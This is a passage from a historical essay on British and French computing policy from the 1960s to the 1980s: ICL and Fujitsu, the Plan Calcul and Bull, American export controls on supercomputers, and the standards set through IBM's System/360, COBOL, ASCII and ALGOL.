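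The guarantee gave ministers more influence over ICL than their shares ever had. They could monitor its business closely and expected it to consult them about any major change of management or organisation. Pasquali adds that the guarantee stopped a complete takeover by the American manufacturer Univac. ICL's new managing director, Robb Wilmot, then cancelled the company's own work on advanced chips, saying that even if ICL became competitive, it would be only for "a microsecond". He arranged to use Fujitsu's technology instead. British officials in Tokyo gave the agreement political support, even though the government's policy had begun as an attempt to avoid dependence on foreign manufacturers.

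Fujitsu's chips made ICL's mainframes competitive again, and the mainframes earned most of ICL's profits. But ICL now relied on a supplier with far more money than it had. The British company Standard Telephones and Cables bought ICL in 1984 and soon ran into a financial crisis. In 1990 Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 per cent of ICL for $1.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fujitsu Will Buy Control of U.K. Computer Firm* (1990). Fujitsu became the sole owner by 1998, and the ICL name disappeared in 2002.

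### Women programmers and large machines

In *Programmed Inequality* (2017), the historian Mar Hicks argues that Britain's computing declined partly because the civil service, the country's largest computer user, pushed aside its trained computing workers, most of whom were women. When the service introduced equal pay in the 1950s, it excluded the grades that operated office machines, on the grounds that so few men worked in them that there was no male wage to match. Once senior officials came to see computers as management tools, they wanted young men with management prospects to run them. Hicks describes a woman programmer who in 1959 trained two newcomers while doing her usual work, and then became their assistant.

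Many of the men left computing, and the government was soon short of programmers. Hicks argues that officials responded by favouring large, centralised mainframes, which a few trusted men could control, and that they pressed the industry to merge and build them. By the time ICL delivered such machines, many customers wanted smaller ones.

Hicks's evidence on how women were treated is strong, since much of it comes from the civil service's own records of pay and grading. The purchasing rules also fit the argument, because they favoured ICL only for large computers, and Benn wanted ICL to develop a very large system for government departments and universities.

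The last step in Hicks's argument, from staffing to the failure of an industry, is easier to criticize. The reasons Reid gives for the merger, such as American competition and Benn's need for a showpiece, would have applied whoever did the programming. American employers also came to prefer men as programmers in these years, yet the American industry flourished. Hicks's defenders can reply that the United States had many more programmers and several strong manufacturers, so wasting women's skills harmed its industry less. Smaller machines might not have saved the British industry either. British firms built minicomputers from the 1960s, and American competitors drove most of them out of the market within about a decade. Hamilton (1997), in *Continuous Path*, blames the companies' own cultures and ineffectual government policy.

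### Was ICL a failure?

Hamilton also objects to how historians of British computing define success. They tend to call an industry a failure unless it is a major competitor in the world market, though a country may gain more from using computers widely than from making them. David Edgerton has made a similar but broader case against "declinism", the habit of treating Britain's modern history as a failure and looking for someone to blame. In *Science, Technology and the British Industrial "Decline"* (1996), Edgerton points out that Britain spent more on research after the war than any capitalist country except the United States. Other countries grew faster largely because they were catching up, so Britain's slower growth can be explained without assuming it was unusually hostile to science or business.

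France and Germany both appear to have spent more than Britain on supporting computing, but neither ended up with a lasting rival to IBM. Hall counts £139 million of French research support for computing between 1966 and 1975 and £365 million of German support from 1967, against £31 million in Britain. His British total looks too low, given the £40 million he mentions elsewhere for ICL alone, but the order of the three countries is probably right. This comparison makes the declinist story hard to believe. Its purest version is *The sinking of British IT*, in which Sharpe, who edited the trade paper *Computing*, insists that proper action by managers and owners would have saved the British industry.

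By the end of the 1980s, ICL was smaller than its main European competitors but in better financial health. Its sales in 1989 were about $2.9 billion, compared with $7.3 billion for Olivetti and $6.5 billion for the French firm Bull. A company profile from the early 1990s, *ICL plc*, describes ICL as the most successful and profitable information technology company in Europe, though Fujitsu owned it by then.

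Edgerton's argument is a good reason to stop treating ICL as a uniquely British disgrace, but it does not show that ICL gave Britain influence over the rules. American export controls, for example, limited which computers ICL could sell to communist countries.

ICL did have some influence through standards bodies. Cyril Holland Martin, a director of ICT, was the driving force behind the European Computer Manufacturers Association in the early 1960s, and John Pinkerton, the engineer who had built LEO, later played a major part in its standards work. In 1984 ICL, Bull and Siemens agreed on common standards for systems based on Unix, an operating system that ran on many makers' machines. They wanted to loosen IBM's hold on its customers by letting software move between manufacturers. The group became X/Open, and by 1990 it had 21 shareholders, including most of the world's major computer companies.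 David Talbot, a former ICL manager, thought X/Open was the only strategic success among the company's joint ventures, though arguably too little and too late.

This is the clearest case of ICL helping to shape rules that others adopted, and it owed more to an alliance of customers and manufacturers than to the 1968 merger. Foreign ownership then weakened ICL's place in such alliances. After Fujitsu bought ICL, it was no longer a member of the Round Table through which Europe's largest electronics firms dealt with the European Commission. Ministers obtained an assurance, though, that ICL would still count as British for joint research, according to Hansard's *Joint European Research*.

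### Inmos and Arm

Britain has since produced a computing company, Arm, whose designs much of the world depends on. Arm, which is based in Cambridge, licenses its processor designs to other companies, which build them into almost every smartphone. Arguing for sovereign AI in *24 Months*, the technology secretary, Kendall, traces Arm's success to the Labour government's investment in the semiconductor company Inmos in the 1970s. Kendall writes that former Inmos staff helped to build Arm, and that Arm's chip designs came out of "that publicly backed bet".

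Kendall's account of the designs is wrong, because Arm's architecture did not come from Inmos. The National Enterprise Board founded Inmos in 1978 and committed £50 million to it. Its best-known product was the transputer, a processor that engineers could link to many others to share a task. The government sold its majority stake to Thorn EMI in 1984, and a Franco-Italian company later bought the business. Sophie Wilson and Steve Furber designed Arm's processor separately at Acorn, a Cambridge maker of small computers, and the first one worked in 1985. In 1990 Acorn, Apple and the chip company VLSI Technology set up Arm as a joint venture, and its founding team were engineers from Acorn. Inmos staff may well have contributed later.

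Acorn did have another kind of public help. The BBC chose it to build the computer for a national series about computing, and the government paid half the price when schools bought approved British machines, including Acorn's. This is a better precedent than Inmos for Kendall's case for buying British, because Inmos was an investment, not a "procurement decision" as Kendall calls it.

Arm's success gave the British state little say in how anyone uses the designs. The company decides who gets a licence and on what terms, within the export laws that apply to it. In 2019 it told staff to suspend business with the Chinese firm Huawei because some of Arm's designs contained American technology and so might fall under American restrictions. Arm resumed supplies after concluding that its main designs were British in origin.

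The state has had more influence over who owns Arm. When the Japanese investor SoftBank bought the company for about £24 billion in 2016, ministers welcomed the sale. SoftBank gave binding undertakings to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and to double the British workforce within five years, but these did not cover licensing. In 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia, the American chip company, for $40 billion. Britain's competition authority found that Nvidia could use the purchase to restrict its rivals' access to Arm's designs, and ministers ordered a deeper inquiry that also covered national security. The European Commission opened its own investigation, and the American Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned it in February 2022.

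British regulators therefore helped to stop the sale of Arm, though it is impossible to say whether they could have done so alone. Their power came from merger law, and American and European officials had similar power even though their countries had not created the company. That power did not extend to Arm's other decisions, such as where to list its shares. British ministers lobbied for London, but SoftBank listed the shares in New York in 2023.

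## What did France's Plan Calcul buy?

In Britain, the companies that could build computers were mostly not the ones with office customers, which was a major reason British sales stayed low. In France, one company had both the technical ability and the customers but still failed. Compagnie des Machines Bull began making punched-card equipment in Paris in 1931, under the patents of a Norwegian engineer, Fredrik Rosing Bull. According to its own history, the company overtook IBM in the French market in 1948.

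Bull then moved into electronics and kept its customers. Its Gamma 3, a valve calculator, came out in the early 1950s, and from 1955 a version with a magnetic drum could store its own program. Bull also sold abroad, and the French defence engineer Boucher, in *Informatique non américaine*, credits Bull and IBM with bringing the first commercial valve computers to West Germany.

### How Bull came under American control

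The IBM 1401, the office computer that did Bull the most harm, sold more than 10,000 units and was partly a French idea. Mounier-Kuhn's *Les périphériques, un objet central* describes how IBM approved an accounting machine in 1956 that its French engineers had conceived, then moved the project to one of its laboratories in the United States. The Americans turned it into the 1401 by replacing the plugboard with a stored program and adding a printer that ran at 600 lines a minute.

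Mounier-Kuhn (1995), in *Un exportateur dynamique mais vulnérable*, traces Bull's crisis to such small business computers and to the cost of leasing. Most customers rented their equipment, so Bull paid to build each machine up front and recovered the money over several years. Even a popular product therefore used up cash. Agreements with British Tabulating Machine and Remington Rand had also encouraged Bull to invest in conventional punched-card equipment just before the 1401 made that equipment look old. Meanwhile, Bull was spending heavily on the Gamma 60, a very large multitasking computer that reached the market late. Bull had good engineers and plenty of customers, but it didn't have the capital to finance both its research and its leases.

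General Electric, the American electrical company, offered to buy a fifth of Bull for a reported $40 million. The French government blocked the offer, and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the finance minister, called for "a purely French solution", according to Time's *France Gored Bull*. The Ministry of Industry drafted a plan that gave Bull a leading part alongside SEA, a small company with inventive designs. Research officials soon replaced it with one under CSF, an electronics group. Mounier-Kuhn thinks these manoeuvres weakened Bull further. In the spring of 1964 Bull accepted a deal with General Electric after all, and the government approved it in May.

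American ownership affected what Bull could export. Western governments agreed what not to sell to communist countries in a committee called COCOM. Britain and France both asked it to let their companies arrange for computers to be made in Czechoslovakia. The State Department's *Current Economic Developments* reported that American officials believed the British machines used no American parts or technology. Bull's machines did use them, and General Electric also held a majority of the company, so it applied to two American government departments for permission.

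### The computers that Washington withheld

In 1964 Control Data, a Minneapolis company, announced a series of computers that included the 6600, then the fastest in the world. The French atomic energy commission (CEA), which worked on both civil nuclear power and weapons, wanted one. Weapons designers use such machines to calculate how a device will explode. No French company made anything comparable.

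According to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013), President Kennedy made any American help in August 1963 conditional on France joining its nuclear forces to NATO and on French nuclear policy respecting the McMahon Act, the American law on nuclear secrets. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* confirmed in April 1964 that the United States opposed new national nuclear forces unless their owners assigned them to NATO.

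Officials still had to decide whether a computer counted as help. Late in 1964, Secretary of State Rusk discussed two proposed computer sales to France and a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*. He wanted to supply the uranium because the United States had promised it in a 1959 agreement and the amount would make little difference to the French programme. No agreement covered the computers. He thought the main question was whether blocking the sales would hold back French weapons enough to justify interfering in trade, and he put off his answer.

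Washington refused the export licence in May 1965, according to Mounier-Kuhn. Other accounts give May 1966, which may be when the quarrel became public. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that let the CEA's civil side buy American computers. It received a 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. The ban still applied to the division that designed weapons.

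That part of the ban was still in force nine years later. In 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the French that he would look kindly on a request for the 7600, Control Data's next large machine, and they ordered one. But when the company applied for a licence in July 1975, officials balked because their written instructions still forbade the sale. IBM also complained because the government had told it to stay away from the same customer. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Kissinger's advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed allowing the French one advanced computer from any American manufacturer. Colleagues wanted something in return, such as France signing the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but the two advisers doubted that a single computer gave the United States enough leverage for that.

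Kissinger rejected their proposal, and a French official was still asking about the computer in November, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975). By May 1976 Kissinger had changed his mind, and he recommended an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that the French programme was so advanced that a refusal might slow it but would not stop it, and that the French could try to combine several smaller American computers they already owned. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* notes that Ford indicated no decision on the memorandum.

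The refusal is a clear case of a country using a technical lead as leverage over another state. The only suppliers of the fastest machines were American, and a licensing law let US officials stop a sale. Yet France changed none of the policies that Washington objected to. It left NATO's integrated command in 1966 and tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The refusal probably caused France delay and inconvenience, though the American documents don't show how much. The ban was also narrow. By 1969, by Mounier-Kuhn's figures, France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other European country, and seven of them were from the 6600's series.

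### What the plan set up

The idea for the Plan Calcul, France's national computing programme, predated the refusal that is often given as the reason for it. Government planners proposed a programme in 1962, and officials were using the name by 1964. The sale of Bull and then the refusal made the idea urgent. President de Gaulle's government launched the plan in 1966.

The plan did little to supply the kind of computer that Washington had withheld. According to Mounier-Kuhn, it aimed to produce a range of medium-sized machines for administration and business, and included only a very vague project for a large one. The most powerful computer it produced, the Iris 80 of 1969, roughly matched a System/360 model well below the 360/91 that the CEA had bought from IBM the year before. The weapons designers still needed American machines, which is why they were asking for a 7600 in 1975.

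The plan had several parts, each with its own job.

| Body | Job | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Délégation à l'informatique | Government office that directed the plan and influenced public orders | Abolished in 1974 |
| CII | Build and sell computers | Merged with Honeywell-Bull from 1975 |
| SPERAC | Make peripherals, such as disks, tape drives and screens | Absorbed by CII in 1970 |
| Sescosem | Make semiconductors | Became part of what is now STMicroelectronics |
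| IRIA | Public research in computing and automatic control | Became Inria |

The Délégation's first head, Robert Galley, came from the CEA. The government created CII by merging SEA with CAE, which had supplied computers for the nuclear programme. It left out Bull because General Electric now controlled it, although Bull still had the best connections to French offices. The plan therefore gave France the split that Britain had suffered from, since the government supported CII while Bull had the office customers.

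On 16 November 1966, the government sent parliament a bill to create IRIA. Officials had argued over whether to place it inside the CNRS, the national research organisation, before deciding to make it separate. But they gave it a modest budget for its own research. *Code Source 1967 1977*, a history of the institute's first decade, suggests that this was a precaution, since French public institutes had seldom been very independent in practice.

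### Where the money went

According to Peter Hall, France spent far more than Britain on supporting computing. Much of the money went to companies that never became competitive, and SPERAC is the best-documented case.

SPERAC belonged jointly to Thomson, an electronics group, and Compagnie des Compteurs, which made meters and magnetic tape drives. Both had wanted a share in CII and had been turned down. The tape drives were successful at first. Compagnie des Compteurs exported 500 of them, some to ICT in Britain, which accounted for 62 per cent of the tape drive department's sales in 1966. The state promised SPERAC 81.5 million francs in subsidies for 1967 to 1971, plus 18 million in research contracts.

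By early 1967 two of the tape drives were obsolete. A new disk unit ran late, and in 1968 SPERAC did about half the business it had forecast. Its first significant products appeared only in 1969, and CII found them unreliable or unsuitable, so SPERAC tried to sell them in Romania. Mounier-Kuhn estimates that SPERAC had cost taxpayers about 50 million francs by the time it closed in April 1970. Many witnesses told him that the parent companies had used SPERAC to get rid of loss-making work at public expense.

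Other French makers of peripherals did better in the same years. The Ministry of the Armies had refused to give SPERAC preference over its rivals, because it was already paying some of them for research, and CII wanted to choose its own suppliers. Public bodies therefore held competitions. SINTRA, an independent company, won a strong position in display screens with a model it designed for air defence, and Thomson improved its own screens in response. The comparison suggests that public orders could help French companies without a national champion, though it is not a fair test of competition against subsidy, since a screen costs far less to develop than a range of computers.

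### The state as customer

The government also steered computer orders toward CII, which caused arguments inside the administration. In May 1968 officials were considering which computers to buy for air traffic control and, separately, which central computer to choose for the Ministry of Equipment. The transport ministry wrote to the head of the Délégation about air traffic control in July, and the matter was still under discussion in September. The transport ministry would be held responsible for aircraft safety if the computers failed, while the Délégation had to find customers for a new company.

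*Plan Calcul* (2022), a study in *Business History Review* that draws partly on archival papers about these purchases, argues that the plan turned into an "arsenal" programme. In a state arsenal, the government decides what to make, pays for it and takes most of the output, as it might with cannon or warships. Ministers had hoped to avoid this and create a self-supporting business, but the state became the plan's funder, entrepreneur and client.

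The American government also funded and bought computing, most of all through the air-defence work that paid for so much of IBM's engineering, so state money alone can't explain the difference between IBM and CII. IBM could use what it learned from defence in products for thousands of private customers, and CII had far fewer. The French state seems to have done more damage as an entrepreneur than as a funder or client. Officials chose which companies would merge and what sort of computers they would build, and they excluded Bull on grounds of nationality. A private owner short of customers might have chosen differently.

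Being part of the plan could even put customers off. According to a May 1968 note cited by Mounier-Kuhn, SPERAC's official backing was a commercial handicap. The note is not about CII, but CII's salesmen may well have met the same suspicion.

### French computers, American designs

The Iris 50, which Bull's history names as CII's first computer, was the first that CII designed itself. CII also sold the 10070, a Sigma 7 made in France under licence from a Californian company, Scientific Data Systems (SDS). Reliance on American technology had begun earlier. According to Patstec, a French programme that documents the heritage of science and technology, CAE bought its know-how mainly from the American company TRW and took on staff who had left Bull.

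Licensing gave CII something to sell immediately, but left it with computers that could not all run the same programs. Pierre Audoin, who helped run the Délégation, presented the plan as a success in an official account in 1974. Mounier-Kuhn calls the account a political text and points out that it refers to CII's "range" throughout without mentioning that the models were incompatible. The omission matters because a customer who outgrew one CII computer had little reason to buy the next from CII if the old programs would not run on it.

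The disks are a better argument for licensing. SPERAC could not supply them in time, so CII imported disk units from SDS and Control Data or made them under licence. Control Data's Minneapolis factory had a production line with CII's name on it. Around 1970 CII began to improve one of Control Data's designs, and it put the improved version into production in 1973. It then developed its own magnetic heads from research at a laboratory in Grenoble. By the mid-1970s it was making high-quality disks of its own, and in the 1980s Bull tried to sell a later model to IBM for its personal computers.

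Licences let CII learn but gave it no say over the designs. Control Data was willing to sell disks to a French national champion in the same years that American officials stopped it from selling computers to French weapons designers. France's access to each product depended on decisions made in the United States.

### Unidata and the merger

By the early 1970s CII was too small to pay for a full range of computers. In 1973 it formed Unidata with Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands to build a common range. Siemens also needed partners, because its computers were based on an IBM-compatible design from the American company RCA, which had left the computer business in 1971. The West German government quietly supported the venture.

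Unidata lasted about two years. Boucher puts much of the blame on Philips, which he says cared more about using the Unidata name than about keeping to the agreed specifications. He adds that France dropped the project after Giscard d'Estaing won the presidency in May 1974. In 1975, Giscard's government chose to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull instead. Honeywell-Bull was the old Bull, which General Electric had sold to Honeywell, another American company, in 1970. Boucher had promoted the Plan Calcul in the defence ministry, so he was not neutral, but he spreads the blame fairly widely.

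A commentator on the French website Colidre calls the withdrawal a monumental error and argues that Europe could have followed the model of Airbus, the aircraft maker set up jointly by several countries. Siemens's later record gives this view some support. It kept the Unidata architecture, dropped the name, and held a steady share of the company mainframe market until small computers changed the business, so the design was at least good enough to sell. But Siemens had a large home market and a government willing to keep paying, and it bought its biggest machines from Fujitsu. The three Unidata partners had trouble agreeing on specifications and might not have done as well together.

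The merger also had some merit, since it brought CII's engineers together with Bull's customers ten years after the government had separated them. But it left the company with product lines from four different origins, and it caused a political row about whether France had given up the independence that the plan was meant to secure. French shareholders held a small majority, and Honeywell kept 47 per cent.

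Outsiders could reasonably wonder how French the resulting company was. According to Boucher, CII-Honeywell-Bull had about 5 per cent of the value of computers installed in West Germany at the start of 1980, against 38 per cent for IBM and 17 per cent for Siemens. Boucher also says that American companies supplied 86 per cent of the machines there that cost more than 250,000 marks. His percentages add up to that total only if CII-Honeywell-Bull counts as American.

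### What lasted

The plan failed to make France independent in computers. Its champion lasted less than ten years, and a French government chose to put it back into partnership with an American company. The state nationalised the merged firm in 1982 and renamed it Bull. According to Bull, it was the leading European computer manufacturer by 1987, but this was partly because it had bought other companies, and it was soon in trouble again. During that crisis, the government told a deputy of the Assemblée nationale that European industry controlled only 10 per cent of world computer production, compared with nearly 60 per cent for American companies and 25 per cent for Japanese ones.

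The plan's research institute, IRIA, did much better than the manufacturers. Now called Inria, it is still France's national institute for computing research. It hosted Cyclades, the pioneering French network, and now takes part in evaluating AI models. It never had to win customers from IBM, and it could train researchers who would be useful whichever company survived. It also cost little compared with supporting a computer manufacturer. IRIA is the part of the plan that is easiest to defend as a success, though it did the least to create an independent industry, which was the plan's main aim.

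The companies also trained people, and some of those people's skills outlasted the firms. Disk engineers moved from SEA to CII and then to Bull. Sescosem's semiconductor business passed through Thomson into the Franco-Italian company that later bought Inmos from its British owner. It is hard to know how much credit the plan deserves for this, because French universities and defence laboratories were training engineers anyway. The Micral, an early microcomputer from 1973 and one of the best-known French machines of the period, came from R2E, a small company outside the plan. CII-Honeywell-Bull bought control of R2E in 1978.

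Bull turned to supercomputers in the 2000s and later led the consortium that built JUPITER in Germany. JUPITER is Europe's first exascale computer, which means it can perform a billion billion operations a second. France can now build the kind of machine it could not buy in 1965. But JUPITER's main processors come from Nvidia, so American export law still matters to anyone who wants another. In 2025 Atos, which had bought Bull in 2014, agreed to sell the business to the French state.

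## Who made the rules of mainframe computing instead?

IBM and the American government made most of the rules that mainframe users lived with in the 1960s and 1970s. IBM did it by selling a family of computers that customers found expensive to switch away from, and the government by attaching conditions to the computers it bought and the components it let other countries have. Europeans contributed a good deal to formal standards and to the theory of programming, but the clearest case of Europeans changing IBM's conduct came in 1984, through competition law.

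### System/360 and the cost of leaving

Before 1964, a company that outgrew its computer usually had to rewrite its programs for the next one. *The Ancient History of System/360*, in Invention & Technology, describes even IBM's own machines as "a hodgepodge". IBM gave the problem to a task force of thirteen senior staff, who reported in January 1962. According to the online History of Computer Communications, they wanted a single compatible family of computers for business and science, with a standard interface for all peripherals. They expected the programming alone to cost $125 million, when IBM was spending $10 million a year on it. The Computer History Museum puts the eventual cost of the whole project at more than $5 billion.

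IBM announced the System/360 family of computers in April 1964. All the models could run the same programs because they used the same instructions and data formats. IBM said customers ordered more than 1,000 in the first month.

Compatibility also changed the cost of leaving IBM. Suppose an insurer has 400 programs, and each would cost $5,000 to rewrite. Before 1964 it faced that $2 million bill whenever it replaced its computer, whoever made the new one, so it had some reason to look at every maker's machines. Once it has moved to System/360, it can buy a bigger IBM model and rewrite nothing, while a rival's machine with a different design has to be worth $2 million more to it. Vickers (2008) argues in *A Tale of Two EC Cases* that by making it cheaper to move between its own machines, IBM made it relatively more expensive to move to anyone else's. Vickers had worked on IBM's legal defence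 as a very junior economist, but this part of the argument does not favour the company.

The same thing happened with peripherals. IBM's 2311 disk drive had a standard interface, and the Computer History Museum credits it with giving rise to an industry of "plug-compatible" drives from companies such as Control Data and Memorex. Customers gained a choice of suppliers, but the suppliers had tied themselves to IBM's design. As Vickers wrote, "Plug-compatibility requires timely knowledge of plug-hole design", and only IBM knew when the design would change. Every compatible product also gave buyers another reason to choose an IBM system.

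Even the Soviet Union followed IBM. Aldrich's *GCHQ and UK Computer Policy* quotes Teddy Poulden, a GCHQ official who advised the British government on computers in the early 1970s. Poulden pointed out that Soviet engineers had designed their new Ryad computers to run IBM software because this was one of the easiest ways to improve performance. No American official had asked them to, and Washington would have preferred that they not have the software at all.

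Technical skill counted, since IBM's engineers did difficult and original work on System/360, but Ferranti's engineers had done original work too. IBM also had thousands of customers, whose rental payments could fund a $5 billion project and who then had good reasons to stay with the company.

### What Washington could require as a buyer

In May 1959 Charles Phillips, an official at the US Defense Department, gathered about forty people from computer companies, government agencies and other large users at the Pentagon. The department had many makes of computer, and Phillips wanted one language for business programs on all of them. A committee mainly of manufacturers and federal agencies produced COBOL, which borrowed heavily from a language that Grace Hopper's team had written for UNIVAC. COBOL statements resemble English, such as "SUBTRACT TAX FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY". Each make of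 computer has its own compiler, a program that translates these statements into that machine's instructions.

IBM and Honeywell had their own business languages and might have kept to them. But the Defense Department announced that it would not buy or rent a computer without a COBOL compiler unless the maker could show that the machine did not need one. Manufacturers soon supplied compilers, which their other customers could also use. In the 1970s a Navy unit tested compilers against the COBOL standard, and federal agencies required the test before buying. COBOL programs still needed some rewriting to move between makes of computer, since compilers differed in detail, but much less than programs written in a machine's own code.

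The government tried the same method with character codes. A computer stores each letter as a number, and manufacturers chose different numbers. A capital A is 65 in ASCII, the American Standard Code for Information Interchange, and 193 in the code IBM used on System/360. ASCII was the first product of an American standards committee formed in 1960, according to the CIA's *Chronology of Events Leading to the Recommendation on the ASCII*. In 1965 the Commerce Department asked manufacturers what it would cost them if ASCII became a federal standard. Its letter to the CIA, *American Standard Code for Information Interchange (ASCII)* (1965), shows that it also asked the agencies that used computers for their views.

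In March 1968 President Johnson directed that every computer entering the federal inventory from 1 July 1969 be able to use ASCII. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory now called NIST, published ASCII as its first federal computing standard in *Code for Information Interchange* (1968). The Commerce Secretary reminded departments of the President's requirement in *Application of Federal ADP Code and Media Standards* (1969).

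NIST's later history of the same name, *Code for Information Interchange*, gives the bureau too much credit in saying it "sealed the fate of ASCII". Johnson's order required new machines to be capable of using ASCII, but it did not make anybody use it. MuckRock's *CIA archives document Agency's decades of ASCII woes* quotes a prediction that agencies would not follow the guidelines "even in a token manner". The order could influence new products more easily than systems already in use. IBM's mainframes kept storing text in IBM's code because their owners had years of files in it. ASCII did much better on minicomputers, terminals and later personal computers, whose buyers had few old files to convert.

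British ministers used government purchasing to send orders to ICL, while American officials used it to make every manufacturer meet a technical condition. Britain could have set such a condition too, but its government bought so few computers that it had far less to offer a manufacturer than Washington did.

### What the committees could do

European manufacturers had their own standards body. In 1960 Bull, ICT and IBM's European arm invited the other manufacturers to a meeting, and the European Computer Manufacturers Association (ECMA) began work the next year. IBM made computers in Europe, so it was a member from the start. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) ran a separate computing committee in which each country's national standards body had a vote. The Americans provided the committee's secretariat.

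The committees had real influence over what a standard contained. The first version of ASCII, in 1963, had no lowercase letters. An international telegraph committee proposed adding them that year, ISO's committee agreed, and the Americans included them in their 1967 version. The international code also left a few positions free for national use, so British equipment could have a pound sign and Scandinavian equipment its extra vowels. NIST's *Some Evolving Conventions and Standards For Character Information* describes ASCII as the American version of an international code, and adds that many countries gave their own versions mandatory legal status. A delegate from a country that sold few computers could win an argument of this kind, and the delegate's government could then make the result law.

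Neither ECMA nor ISO could make a manufacturer use a standard. IBM could support the international code in Geneva while selling computers that stored text in a different code. The committees had even less influence over System/360's instruction set, which IBM had no reason to submit to them. When the American government adopted a standard for attaching peripherals to mainframes in 1979, it based the standard on IBM's interface.

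### ALGOL 60

Programming languages are a fairer test of what research standing could achieve, because designing one does not require a factory. In January 1960, thirteen people met in Paris to finish ALGOL 60, a language for scientific calculation. Seven came from Europe, including Mike Woodger of Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Bernard Vauquois of Grenoble. Peter Naur, a Dane, edited their report.

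The report set out the language's grammar in formal rules. One rule defines an unsigned integer as either a digit or an unsigned integer followed by a digit, which covers every whole number in a single line. Compiler writers could work from such rules without guessing what the designers had meant. ALGOL also let programmers divide a program into blocks with their own private names, and let a procedure call itself. Computer scientists admired it, used it to publish their algorithms, and carried its ideas into later languages such as Pascal.

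Most working scientists used Fortran, which IBM had released in 1957. By the time ALGOL was ready, IBM's scientific customers already had libraries of Fortran programs. Their user group, SHARE, supported ALGOL at first, but its members stayed with Fortran, and IBM put its effort into Fortran too. ISO did not approve ALGOL as an international recommendation until 1972, too late to make much difference.

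ALGOL's designers were partly to blame for its failure. Their report specified no way to read in data or print results, so each manufacturer invented its own, and programs did not transfer easily from one make to another. This flaw might have been enough to make the language fail even without IBM, although Fortran also had incompatible dialects and many computer scientists thought COBOL clumsy. Fortran had the support of IBM's customers and COBOL had the Defense Department's purchasing rule, but nobody with that much buying power required ALGOL.

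ALGOL's failure was not specifically European either. Six of its thirteen designers were American, including John Backus, who had led the work on Fortran. The American manufacturer Burroughs designed large computers around ALGOL, but they did not displace Fortran. In Britain, Elliott Brothers sold a small computer with a good ALGOL compiler, written by a team under Tony Hoare, but the company had only a small share of a modest market.

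### American components and British exports

The United States had refused the French a Control Data 6600 under its own export law. Sales to communist countries also had to go through COCOM, the Western committee on strategic exports. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), written for the US Congress, describes a committee that began in January 1950 with no treaty and no power of enforcement. COCOM kept separate lists of munitions, atomic materials and civilian goods with military uses, which included computers. To sell a listed computer, a company had to ask its government to request an exception, and all the members had to agree.

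Britain, like every other COCOM member, therefore had a veto, but it had little use for it because it usually wanted sales to go ahead. In 1977 COCOM considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States had objected to 30 of those.

American law added a second control by requiring British companies to get a licence from Washington before reselling American goods they had bought. A government could defy COCOM by declaring a national-interest exception, as members had done about a dozen times in thirty years. But a British minister who did this for ICL would have put the company's supply of American parts at risk. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), an archival history of British export controls, lists Motorola, RCA, Fairchild and Control Data among ICL's suppliers.

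ICL had been trying to sell to the Soviet Union since the year it was founded. In April 1968 Soviet officials offered a British trade delegation a bulk order and a monopoly of their market, then thought to be worth £200 million. Aldrich found that the Americans threatened to stop exporting computer components to Britain. Harold Wilson meant to stand firm, but he backed down once British diplomats lost access to discussions on defence and trade. In October 1968 an MP asked the President of the Board of Trade what the Americans had said about such sales. Tony Benn answered instead, saying that it would not be appropriate to reveal any country's position (Hansard, 1968).

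Aldrich writes that ICL then concentrated on its home market, but it kept selling to the Russians. Holland (1970), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9*, reported a sale of four System 4 installations for nearly $5.7 million. After visiting Moscow in the winter of 1969, ICL's chairman, John Wall, told Benn that ICL could persuade the Russians to base their new commercial range on System 4 instead of IBM's design. He expected orders of £50 million to £100 million from Eastern Europe over five years.

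A British company had a real chance to set a de facto standard across the Soviet bloc, even though its System 4 was compatible with IBM's System/360. But Wall first needed COCOM's approval for two computers, one of them for Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. He warned Benn that IBM must get "no inkling" of the talks, or it would lobby in Washington to delay the licences. The Russians eventually copied IBM's computers instead.

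The best-documented case began in 1970. ICL wanted to sell two of its 1906A computers to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, which had the most powerful particle accelerator in the world. The United States vetoed the sale because the machines contained American parts. Prime Minister Edward Heath raised the matter with President Nixon in Washington that December. He later reminded Nixon by telegram of a remark at Camp David that such a sale meant much more to the smaller British economy than to the American one.

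Nixon took two months to reply. On 12 May 1971 he wrote that an arrangement "should be possible", according to a note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The memorandum records a meeting at which Henry Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador that Nixon had authorised the British sale. Kissinger said he wanted "some political credit" for a decision already made. The United States did not formally lift its objection until 25 June, so Kissinger was presenting a British export as an American favour to Moscow while officials were still settling the details.

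Heath announced the outcome to MPs in July, saying that the computers were worth over £5 million and that the contract would ensure they served only peaceful purposes (Hansard, 1971). He did not mention another condition. According to *Swimming with the coelacanth*, Britain was to support continued "tight controls" on computers when COCOM next revised its lists.

ICL had a suitable computer, a willing customer and a prime minister prepared to plead for it, but it could not deliver until the United States, which made some of the parts, agreed. The Americans could not simply dictate, though. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* argues that Washington let Britain sell its slower computers to the East in order to keep it engaged with COCOM. British prime ministers had thought about leaving since at least 1959. That possibility won Britain exceptions, one sale at a time, and in return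 for the Serpukhov exception Britain agreed to support the general rule. British officials also had their own reason to stay, since they expected that without COCOM less scrupulous competitors would sell whatever they liked.

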